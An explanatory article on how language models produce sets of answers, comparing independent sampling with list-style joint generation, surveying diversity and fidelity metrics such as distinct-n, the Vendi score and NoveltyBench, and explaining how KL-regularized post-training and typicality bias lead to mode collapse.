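# Joint versus independent generation and the diversity of language model outputs

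## Two ways to get many answers from one model

A language model can give many answers to one question in two ways. In independent sampling, which some papers call parallel sampling, someone sends the same prompt in separate calls, so no answer can depend on another. In joint generation, the model produces several answers, and later ones depend on earlier ones. The simplest case is a request for a list.

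People want sets of answers for many purposes, such as finding ideas for a story, making several attempts at a maths problem, or simulating the replies to an opinion survey. The two ways of getting them are not interchangeable for today's assistants, because separate calls often return nearly the same answer, while a list from the same model varies more. The explanation depends on how a model draws an answer and what its makers do to it before release.

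### How a model draws an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and for a marker that ends the answer. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws the end marker. This is called ancestral sampling.

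Suppose the prompt asks for a US state, and the model gives "New" a probability of 0.2 as the first token. With "New" in place it might give "York" 0.6, while "Jersey", "Mexico" and "Hampshire" share most of the rest. The answer "New York" then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, if we ignore the small chance that the text runs on. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) states the general rule. For an answer y, made of the tokens t₁ to tₘ, after a prompt x:

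p(y | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(end | x, t₁, …, tₘ)

Every prompt gives a model an implicit distribution over complete answers, and each call draws one answer from it. The distribution depends on the whole prompt, including its formatting. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, told 44 models to "Pick a word" and got "serendipity" in 41% of the pooled answers. When the same prompt also asked for the reply in JSON, a data format that software reads, the share rose to 64%.

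Temperature is a setting, T, that reshapes each next-token distribution before the draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 keep those probabilities at T = 1, but change to about 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 0.5, and to 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the draw always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. As T grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary, sensible or not, approaches the same probability. Temperature adjusts one token at a time. Applying the same power to the probabilities of whole answers would be a different operation, and *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* notes that sampling exactly from the resulting distribution is intractable.

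Users cannot always change the temperature. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put one-word questions to 105 models through a service that passes calls on to hosting providers, and requested a temperature of 0, at which repeated calls should give the same answer. The spread of answers did not shrink for 47 of the models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, report that the closed models they tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, do not allow temperature changes in thinking mode, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Users who want different answers from such models mostly have to change the prompt.

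### What post-training adds

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means trained to predict the next token over a very large body of text. It continues the text it is given, so it may or may not answer a question. Post-training is the later training that makes it an assistant.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare several of the model's outputs, developers fit a reward model that predicts the annotators' judgments, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs with a high predicted reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), one reason to use comparisons is that qualities such as politeness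 or creativity are hard to pin down in a single correct response. Another form, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes less compute and trains the language model without a reward model, using triples of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer.

A further stage of training is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, draws a group of responses to the same question and credits each by comparing its reward with those of the rest of the group, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes. This kind of training therefore depends on independent sampling.

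Not every model goes through all of these stages. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went straight from supervised fine-tuning to checkable rewards, because answers to every prompt in its reinforcement learning data could be checked automatically. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning. A finding about "post-trained models" may therefore hold for one training recipe but not another. All of these recipes score answers individually or against other answers, and in their standard form they don't reward a set of answers for being varied.

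### The two regimes as formulas

Write y₁ to yₙ for the n answers. Under independent sampling, the probability of getting exactly this series is

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x) × … × p(yₙ | x)

and every factor comes from the same distribution. Under joint generation it is

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, use much the same notation, in which the regimes differ only in whether each answer is conditioned on the earlier ones. In practice the prompt x usually changes too, since "name a state" becomes "name five states", and the JSON result shows that a change of wording can shift the distribution even when the context contains no earlier answers. Most comparisons between the regimes therefore mix the effect of the wording with the effect of conditioning on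 earlier answers.

The first formula holds only if separate calls share no memory. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment that set language models a graduate economics exam, rests its statistics on this condition. The service it used processes each request in isolation and keeps nothing between requests, so the caller has to supply whatever context a request needs. (A chat app that carries notes from one conversation into the next would break the condition.)

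Independence in this sense does not guarantee variety. Pressing "regenerate" ten times often gives ten phrasings of one idea, and *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* attributes this to the lack of anything in the sampling process that discourages similarity. But the repeats carry information. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) argues that if a question has two readings and a model registers the ambiguity, it should give both readings comparable probabilities, so both should appear across separate samples. More generally, the frequencies over many independent calls estimate p(y | x), while the counts inside a list do not, because each item changes the odds for the next.

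### Variants of joint generation

Researchers use several forms of joint generation, which differ in how earlier answers enter the context, all the text from which the model computes the next token. A list prompt asks for several answers in one response, such as "Tell me five jokes about coffee". With follow-up turns, the user asks for one joke and then another in the same conversation. Iterative sampling also produces one new answer per call, but each call starts a new conversation with the earlier answers pasted into the prompt. In a verbalized distribution, the model writes several answers with a probability next to each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Verbalized Sampling* as a remedy for repetitive output. The table shows what it takes to produce n answers, where k is the number of answers in one response.

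| Way of asking | Context for a later answer | Calls for n answers | Can calls run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | The prompt alone | n | Yes, all of them |
| List prompt | The prompt and the earlier items of the same list | 1, or n/k (rounded up) with several lists | Separate lists can |
| Follow-up turns | The whole conversation so far | n | No |
| Iterative sampling | A new prompt that contains the earlier answers | n | No |
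| Verbalized distribution | The prompt and the earlier answers with their written probabilities | 1, or n/k (rounded up) with several sets | Separate sets can |

Independent calls finish first if there is enough hardware to run them in parallel. Troshin and colleagues point out that a list suits a single processor better, because in thinking mode the model writes one chain of reasoning before giving all the answers, while separate calls need a chain for each answer. However, the longer text slows generation down. Iterative sampling reuses the earlier answers but not the computation behind them, though it gives firmer control over the number of answers. When Troshin and colleagues let five Qwen3 models choose how many solutions to list for a school maths problem, the models returned between 2.3 and 3.9 usable ones on average. Iterative requests for five solutions produced between 4.2 and 5.0.

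Zhang and colleagues found that quality fell when k became too large, so they usually collected their answers from several shorter lists. The answers within each list depend on one another, but the lists are drawn independently, so two lists can be nearly identical. Geng and colleagues observe that variation between lists still depends on random token sampling. When they removed that randomness by using greedy decoding, the list-based methods they tested degraded sharply.

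The model generates the numbers in a verbalized distribution token by token, like any other text, so they need not equal p(y | x), the distribution that separate calls sample from. A user can treat them as an estimate of some distribution in the world, or use them as weights for a random number generator outside the model.

### An example: naming a US state

Zhang and colleagues prompted Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state in 500 separate calls. California came up 475 times (95%), Texas 24 times (4.8%) and Ohio once (0.2%), while the other 47 states never appeared.

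How many different states should a user expect from five such calls? If a state has probability p, all five calls miss it with probability (1 − p)⁵, so it turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The sum of these terms over all states is the expected number of distinct answers:

- California: 1 − 0.05⁵ ≈ 1.00
- Texas: 1 − 0.952⁵ ≈ 0.22
- Ohio: 1 − 0.998⁵ ≈ 0.01

Five calls give about 1.23 different states on average. In 77% of cases all five answers are California, and even a hundred calls would give only about 2.2 different states on average. The answers repeat this much because the model puts most of its probability on one state, which separate calls don't correct, and not because of independence alone. If the model spread its probability evenly over the fifty states, five independent calls would give 4.8 different ones on average. A list of five gives five different states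 if the model follows the instruction, because it is unlikely to repeat a name already on the list.

It is less clear whether the list has the right states in the right proportions. Zhang and colleagues also had the model list all the states, and it named each exactly once, giving each a 2% share. They compared these shares with how often the names occur in about 900 million web documents, a rough proxy for pretraining data because a search for "Washington" also finds the capital and the president. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The separate calls scored 16.16, the list 0.44, and a verbalized distribution, in which the model writes out the probabilities, 0.12. The list included every state but did not reflect that some, such as New York, are mentioned more often than others. If the target had been an equal share for each state,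 the list would have scored better than the verbalized distribution, at 0 versus 0.41.

More variety does not always bring a set of answers closer to its target. Suppose that 95% of a population holds the same view. Five separate calls that all returned this view would represent the population fairly, while a list of five different views would give four of its five places to views held by the remaining 5%. The number of different answers in a set and the accuracy of their proportions are separate properties, so each way of generating answers has to be assessed on both.

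## How diversity and fidelity are measured

Diversity is how much the answers in a set differ from one another. Fidelity is how closely the frequencies of the answers match a reference distribution, such as a survey result. Coverage is the share of acceptable answers that appear at least once, so measuring it requires a list of those answers but not their frequencies. Researchers use dozens of scores for these properties, and the same answers can look varied on one score and repetitive on another.

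### Differences in wording

The cheapest scores compare words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the share of a set's n-grams that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The answers "the dog runs" and "the dog sleeps" contain four 2-grams. "The dog" occurs twice, so there are three different 2-grams and distinct-2 is 3/4, or 0.75. Longer answers tend to score lower simply because common words recur. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses an adjusted version, EAD, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from uniform random draws. For c draws from V possible n-grams, the expected number is V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)ᶜ).

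Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of one sentence's n-grams also occur in another sentence, and self-BLEU averages this over the pairs in a set, so a high value means repetition. In the dog example, one of the two 2-grams in each answer also occurs in the other, an overlap of 0.5. (The full score combines several values of n and penalises short sentences.)

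Neither score separates differences in ideas from differences in phrasing. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. In the first set, the couple sometimes leaves the dog at home, while the second set rephrases a single scene four times. One minus self-BLEU should be higher for the first set, which is more varied, but it was 0.49 for that set and 0.59 for the paraphrases. Scores of this kind were also high for sentences whose words the researchers had shuffled at random.

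The error can reverse a conclusion about a model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from a base model with stories from its post-trained reasoning version. The post-trained version used more varied words, and EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more similar in meaning, and a score based on meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Differences in meaning

Scores based on meaning usually start from an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Mean pairwise distance averages one minus the cosine over all pairs of answers:

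D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Suppose ten answers split evenly between two unrelated ideas, and the cosine similarity is 1 for two answers with the same idea and 0 for two answers with different ideas. Of the 45 pairs, 25 contain different ideas, so D = 25/45 ≈ 0.56. In a large set with m equally common, unrelated ideas, D approaches 1 − 1/m. Going from two ideas to four raises D from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from four to eight adds only 0.125.

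Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles when the number of equally common ideas doubles. It starts from an n × n matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair of answers, with 1 for each answer compared with itself. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n are never negative and add up to 1, so they can go into the formula for entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

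The result is an effective number of dissimilar answers, between 1 and n. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. If answers are either identical or completely dissimilar, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the different answers, so nine copies of one answer and one of another score 1.38. For the sentences about the dog, the Vendi score correctly ranked the varied set (2.69) above the paraphrases (1.92). It doesn't measure the quality of the answers, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it with a measure that does.

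Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether 21 embedding measures capture the number of categories in a dataset, how evenly the items are spread over them, and how far apart the categories are. For each of these three aspects of diversity, they built series of five datasets and checked whether a measure ranked them correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the rank correlation averaged 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used of the measures, did so much worse that they advise against it. The order of the measures depended partly on the embedding model, and it may not carry over to sets of five or ten long answers, because each dataset held 10,000 sentences.

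### Contradictions and useful alternatives

Embeddings can place opposite opinions close together, because both concern the same topic. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, instead used a classifier that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. They compare every pair of answers in both directions:

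score = number of contradictions − number of entailments

Each pair of replies is compared in both directions, so three replies give six comparisons. The score is the number of contradictions minus the number of entailments, so two contradictions, three neutral results and one entailment give 2 − 1 = 1. A refined version weights each result by the classifier's confidence. Because the score is a sum, it can grow with the size of the set, and ten answers need 90 comparisons. The score suits opinions better than jokes, because two unrelated jokes are usually neutral and add nothing to it. Contradictions are also ambiguous evidence of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found many in a model's answers on contested topics, but could not tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent.

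*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts answers that differ in a way that matters to a user. It treats two answers as functionally equivalent unless someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so the same plot with new character names doesn't count as a new story. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts: 100 written by the researchers and 1,000 taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers' prompts cover random choices, facts with many correct answers, creative writing and opinions, and eight people answered each of these prompts for comparison.

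To count the different answers, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The program takes a model's answers one by one and compares each with a random member of every group found so far. The answer joins the first group that matches or starts a new one, and distinctₖ is the number of groups after k answers. (*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts functional differences too, but changes what counts as one from task to task.)

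A second score, utilityₖ, adds quality. It assumes that after each answer a user asks for another with probability p, which the benchmark sets at 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier group is worth nothing, and any other answer has a quality uᵢ between 1 and 10:

utilityₖ = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × uᵢ, summed over the answers that start a new group

If the first of three answers has quality 8, the second repeats it, and the third is new with quality 6, the sum is 8 + 0 + 0.64 × 6 = 11.84. Multiplying by the factor in front, 0.2/0.488, gives a utility of about 4.9. Three different answers of quality 8 would score 8.

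The count doesn't reflect group size, so a group of nine answers counts the same as a group of one. Classifier errors also distort the count. On 100 test pairs, the classifier agreed with human labels 79% of the time according to the paper's main text, and 71% according to its appendix. If the classifier wrongly separated a fifth of equivalent pairs, independently each time, ten versions of one idea would count as about two ideas on average. Small differences between low scores are therefore weak evidence of a difference in diversity.

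### Whether one answer helps to predict the next

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures diversity with the Decan score, which is computed by giving a base model all the answers in one context. If the answers are similar, the earlier ones make the later ones easier to predict. The score therefore uses the same kind of conditional probability as joint generation, except that the base model only scores the text. It doesn't require an embedding model or a trained judge.

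The unit is surprise, the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability, divided by the length of the answer in bytes. The score multiplies two terms:

Decan = C × aₙ, with C = 2⁻ʰ

Here aₙ is the surprise of the last answer when the base model has all the others in context, averaged over random orderings, and h is the average surprise of the answers when the model reads each alone. The factor C lowers the score of gibberish, which stays unpredictable no matter how much of it the model has already read. Suppose ordinary answers have h = 1 bit per byte, so C = 0.5. If the answers are unrelated, aₙ stays near 1 and the score is about 0.5, while near copies might lower aₙ to 0.1 and the score to 0.05. Random characters at 6 bits per byte would score 6 × 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.09.

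The two terms do not always balance. With Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, ten coherent answers that shared three ideas scored 0.19, while a comparable but incoherent set scored 0.29. All three ideas had usually appeared by the tenth answer, so little surprise was left. Khoriaty and colleagues recommend showing the whole curve from a₁ to aₙ in such cases. They acknowledge that they chose the formula after seeing its results on their main benchmark, and that scores from different base models are not directly comparable.

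### Distance from a reference

None of these scores shows whether a set has the right amount of variety. For this, one needs a reference distribution p to compare with the model's distribution q. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

If a population splits 70/30 on a question and a model answers 95/5, the total variation distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. To match the population, a quarter of the model's probability would have to move to the other answer.

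KL divergence, Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), penalises a model heavily for assigning very little probability to an answer that people do give. It is 0.32 in this example but 0.20 with p and q exchanged, so researchers have to state the direction. It becomes infinite if q is zero where p is not. Researchers who estimate q from counts must therefore replace the zeros with a small value, and the result depends on that value.

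Both measures ignore any order among the answers. If everyone in a population chooses 5 on a five-point scale, a model that always answers 4 and one that always answers 1 both have a total variation distance of 1 from that population. Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability has to move, so it is 1 for the first model and 4 for the second. It suits numbers and rating scales, but not unordered categories such as names.

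The collision ratio compares the amount of variety alone. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, who use it to follow models through fine-tuning, start from the chance C that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. This chance is the sum of the squared probabilities, and the ratio divides the model's value by the reference's:

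R = C(q)/C(p) = Σ q(y)² / Σ p(y)²

For the 95/5 model, C(q) = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. For the 70/30 population, C(p) = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so R ≈ 1.56. An R above 1 indicates mode collapse, and an R below 1 indicates too much variety. Exact matches are rare for stories or code, so the average similarity of two independent answers replaces the probability that they match.

| Model's split, population 70/30 | Chance that two answers coincide | R | Total variation | KL divergence (population to model) |
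|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.905 | 1.56 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 50/50 | 0.500 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 30/70 | 0.580 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The last row shows why R cannot be used to measure fidelity. A model that swaps the majority and the minority has exactly the right amount of variety but the largest total variation distance in the table. However, Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two chances is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the population to the model, so a model that closely matches the population must have about the right variety.

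### Why lists need different statistics

Several of these definitions assume independent answers. Friedman and Dieng state this assumption for the Vendi score, and the definition of the collision ratio includes it. Items in one list rarely match, so R calculated from pairs within a list would be near 0 almost regardless of which answers the model tends to produce.

A list is more like a quota sample, in which a survey researcher decides in advance how many people of each kind to include. A model that has learned a 70/30 split can write exactly seven answers of one kind and three of the other every time. Ten random draws from the same population give that result with probability 120 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 27%. Their average total variation distance from 70/30 is 0.11, while the list's is 0, so on ten answers a perfect random sampler looks less faithful than the list. A fair report would give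 the random sampler's average distance at the same sample size, which falls to about 0.01 at a thousand answers.

Dependence between answers in the same list also affects significance tests. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tests numbers from lists and from separate calls in the same way, with a chi-squared test for discrete distributions and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous ones. The standard forms of both tests assume independent draws. Suppose the target is 70% answers of one kind, and each of 100 lists contains exactly seven of that kind and three of another. The total is exactly 700, where independent draws would typically miss by about 14, and a chi-squared test would show an excellent fit. If every list instead contained eight and two, the test would treat the 1,000 answers as independent observations, although there were only 100 independent lists. Distances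 between the observed and target distributions still describe the fit, but the p-values don't have their usual meaning. A sounder analysis treats each list as one observation and measures the variation between lists.

Comparing numbers at the same position across many lists can reveal a problem that is not visible in a single list. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked models for long lists of random numbers. Some lists were reasonably close to uniform, but the first numbers of the lists, collected over many runs, were not uniformly distributed.

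Diversity within a context and diversity across contexts need separate figures. Suppose 100 people each ask for five café names and all get the same five. Each list has five different names, so the average similarity within a list is 0 if we count only exact matches. But two names from different lists match with probability 0.2, and the 500 answers contain only five distinct names. If the model instead chose five different names at random from 500 for each list, the similarity within a list would still be 0, but the similarity across lists would be 0.002. One user looking for ideas cares mostly about similarity within a list, while similarity across lists matters for what many users produce together.

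Published scores often measure diversity within one context or across contexts, but not both. NoveltyBench tests a form of joint generation in which the user keeps asking for a different answer, and counts the different answers within that conversation. This count does not show whether another user would get the same series. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) measures diversity across contexts by collecting many ten-item lists and calculating how many different items they contain and how evenly those items occur.

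A verbalized distribution avoids one source of sampling noise because the written probabilities can be used directly in distance formulas. But the model may write different probabilities on the next call, so evaluators still need to check how much they vary across contexts.

### Fair comparisons

Comparisons need the same number of answers from each method, because extra calls alone raise the number of distinct answers, as in the example of the US states. The maximum Vendi score also rises with the number of answers. If a list contains fewer answers than requested, one can compare equal-sized subsets of the two methods' answers.

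Separate calls can use more compute than a list with the same number of answers, because they repeat reasoning that the list needs only once. Troshin and colleagues compare joint and independent generation under matched compute budgets. Items in a list may also be shorter than separate answers, and length affects both compute and scores. Khoriaty and colleagues cut all answers to a prompt to the same number of bytes before scoring them, and had to drop 111 of their 300 prompts because too little text remained.

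A further control separates the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of earlier answers in the list. It compares the first items of many separately generated lists with answers to the single-answer prompt. Both sets are independent draws, so if the first items vary more, the wording accounts for part of the gain in diversity.

Counting wrong answers inflates measured diversity, since there are usually more wrong answers than right ones. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines validity as the probability that an answer is acceptable, and diversity as the effective number of acceptable answers (the exponential of their entropy) divided by the number that exist. Claude 4 Sonnet's 500 answers about US states were all valid but amounted to only 1.23 effective states out of 50, a diversity of about 0.02. This definition treats all valid answers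 as equally desirable, which suits a request for a random state but not a survey whose answers split 70/30.

Excluding wrong answers can considerably change what a measured loss of diversity means. Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity lost in post-training across all outputs with the loss across correct outputs only. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct outputs, so most of it was a real narrowing. On the programming test MBPP, 38% remained, and the rest came from the disappearance of errors.

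Valid answers also differ in quality, so ranking models by variety alone can favour one with poorer answers. On NoveltyBench, Llama-3.2-1B gave 6.7 different answers out of ten, the most of the 20 models tested, but its utility was only 2.8. Gemma-2-2B gave 5.7 and had the highest utility, at 4.6.

### Agreement with human judgment

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) introduced a test that many later researchers have used. Crowd workers wrote five responses with different content, then picked one and rephrased it five times. A good diversity score should separate the varied sets from the rephrased ones. The table shows the percentage of sets that each method classifies correctly with the best possible threshold, where guessing would give 50%. Khoriaty and colleagues calculated the figures for the Decan score on the same sets.

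| Method | Story endings | Replies to comments | Continuations of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Decan score | 83% | 67% | 79% |
| Mean pairwise distance (Sentence-BERT embeddings) | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings came close to human raters on the replies but not on the other two tasks. On the replies, Stasaski and Hearst's confidence-weighted contradiction score had a correlation of 0.62 with the correct labels, compared with 0.59 for the embedding score and 0.63 for human ratings. These differences were not statistically significant. When Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature instead of the content of human answers, distinct-n tracked the change better than people did. Tevet and Berant took this as a sign that temperature mostly affects form.

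Khoriaty and colleagues point out that workers in the test often chose a dramatic response to rephrase. As a result, the repetitive sets in part of the data contain more surprising text, which could distort scores based on predictability. The responses are also short, so good results on them don't guarantee good results on essays or long stories.

The quality of responses can bias human ratings of their diversity. In Tevet and Berant's pilot study, people gave low diversity ratings to varied but low-quality sets of responses. The researchers then had raters judge quality first and told them to ignore it when rating diversity. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that the same bias may explain why one method's stories were less diverse by human ratings than by the automatic score. Tevet and Berant also found that sets of more than ten responses were too hard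 to judge.

Language models can replace human raters at scale, with precautions. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala first asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, and it chose the second in 87% of cases, even though the order was random. They then had it rate each set separately on a five-point scale, averaged five ratings per set, and compared the averages. Over 70 pairs, this method agreed with five trained annotators 80.6% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but testing any judge for the order effect is easy and worthwhile.

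## Why independent answers become alike after post-training

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's probability on one or a few of the acceptable answers. Users described it before researchers measured it. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post, described drastic biases towards particular completions in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. *Generative AI mode collapse* lists other symptoms, such as steering poems towards rhyme or failing to produce random numbers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) later compared the stages of training and found that RLHF models performed better than supervised fine-tuned models on inputs unlike their training data, but produced less varied outputs.

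Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already given a theoretical reason to expect this similarity in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They showed that training a language model only to maximise reward collapses its distribution. If one answer has the highest reward, giving it every time maximises the average reward. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the model they started with. How much variety survives depends on the size of that penalty and on what the reward contains.

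### The best distribution under a penalty

Write p₀(y | x) for the probability of answer y under the starting model, and r(x, y) for its reward. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises

(average reward under p) − β × KL(p, p₀)

Here KL(p, p₀) is the KL divergence from p to p₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define a distribution G that multiplies each starting probability by an exponential factor:

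G(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve the equation for G for p₀ and substitute it into the penalty, the quantity to maximise becomes β ln Z − β × KL(p, G). The first term does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is p = G. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

A trained model may not reach this optimum. The starting model has often already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which may make p₀ narrower than the base model's distribution.

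### A bias towards typical text

Zhang and colleagues trace mode collapse to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. Annotators may therefore favour conventional answers even when a less conventional one is just as good. As a measure of how typical an answer is, Zhang and colleagues use its log-probability under the base model, and they split the reward into

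r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln p₀(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term is the answer's real quality, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. In the formula for G, the noise multiplies every answer by the same factor and cancels. The bias term becomes exp((α/β) ln p₀), which is p₀ to the power α/β. Together with the p₀ already in the formula, this gives

p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

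When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. The power works like a temperature of 1/γ, but applies to the probabilities of whole answers rather than single tokens. The table shows the effect on four equally good jokes.

| | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 40% | 53% | 84% |
| Joke B | 30% | 30% | 15% |
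| Joke C | 20% | 13% | 1% |
| Joke D | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Chance that two calls give the same joke | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Different jokes expected in five calls | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

At γ = 6, joke D has a probability of about 0.02%, although nobody judged it worse than joke A. The exponent γ depends on the ratio of the bias α to the penalty β, so a weak bias has a strong effect if the penalty is even weaker. The bias is five times the penalty at γ = 6 and equal to it at γ = 2.

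The same theory suggests why the items in a list can differ when the answers from separate calls do not. A completely collapsed model would return its most probable list every time, but a probable list of jokes contains different jokes. Zhang and colleagues derived verbalized sampling from this observation.

A test for bias toward typical text in real data used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. The test compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. A logistic model predicted which response received the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in typicality, measured as average log-probability per token under a base model. The coefficient on this difference, α, was estimated at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error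 of 0.07. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of the higher rating by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. Chance would give 50%, so the tendency is consistent but modest. GPT-4 judged the responses in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, so the results don't reflect human preferences alone.

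These estimates of α cannot be used directly in the formula for γ, because the regression uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. This gives a γ of 1.06 with β = 0.1, but 6.7 with β = 0.001. The regression therefore supports a positive α but does not determine the amount of sharpening.

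It also cannot show what causes the preference. Correctness is only one part of quality, and a clear, complete answer may be both more predictable and more useful. The estimate of α would then include some of the effect of the true reward. Length could also distort the estimate if raters prefer long answers and the later tokens of a long answer are easier to predict. Even if raters did prefer typical text for its own sake, that would not prove that this bias causes mode collapse. A direct test would be to train one model on the original comparisons and another on a subset in which typicality does not predict the raters' choices, then compare the diversity of the models' answers.

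### Small gaps in reward

A bias towards typical text is not necessary for collapse, because the formula for G amplifies any difference in reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make this visible by comparing two answers:

ln(G(y₁)/G(y₂)) = ln(p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Suppose two answers are equally probable at the start and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, perfect training would make the higher-scoring answer e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as probable as the other, practically eliminating the lower-scoring one.

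The same arithmetic can turn a slight majority into near-unanimity. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the log-odds that an annotator prefers one answer equal the difference between the two rewards. If 55% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the rewards differ by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. If the model initially gives both answers equal probability, the optimum is a 55/45 split at β = 1, 88/12 at β = 0.1, and 98/2 at β = 0.05. This can happen even when the annotators are unbiased and the reward model is accurate.

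Inaccurate reward models can give different scores to responses that people consider equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts and compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models. Agreement was lower among responses of similar quality. Part of that drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when there is less variation to explain. Still, training would amplify a score difference just as strongly when it reflects no real difference in quality.

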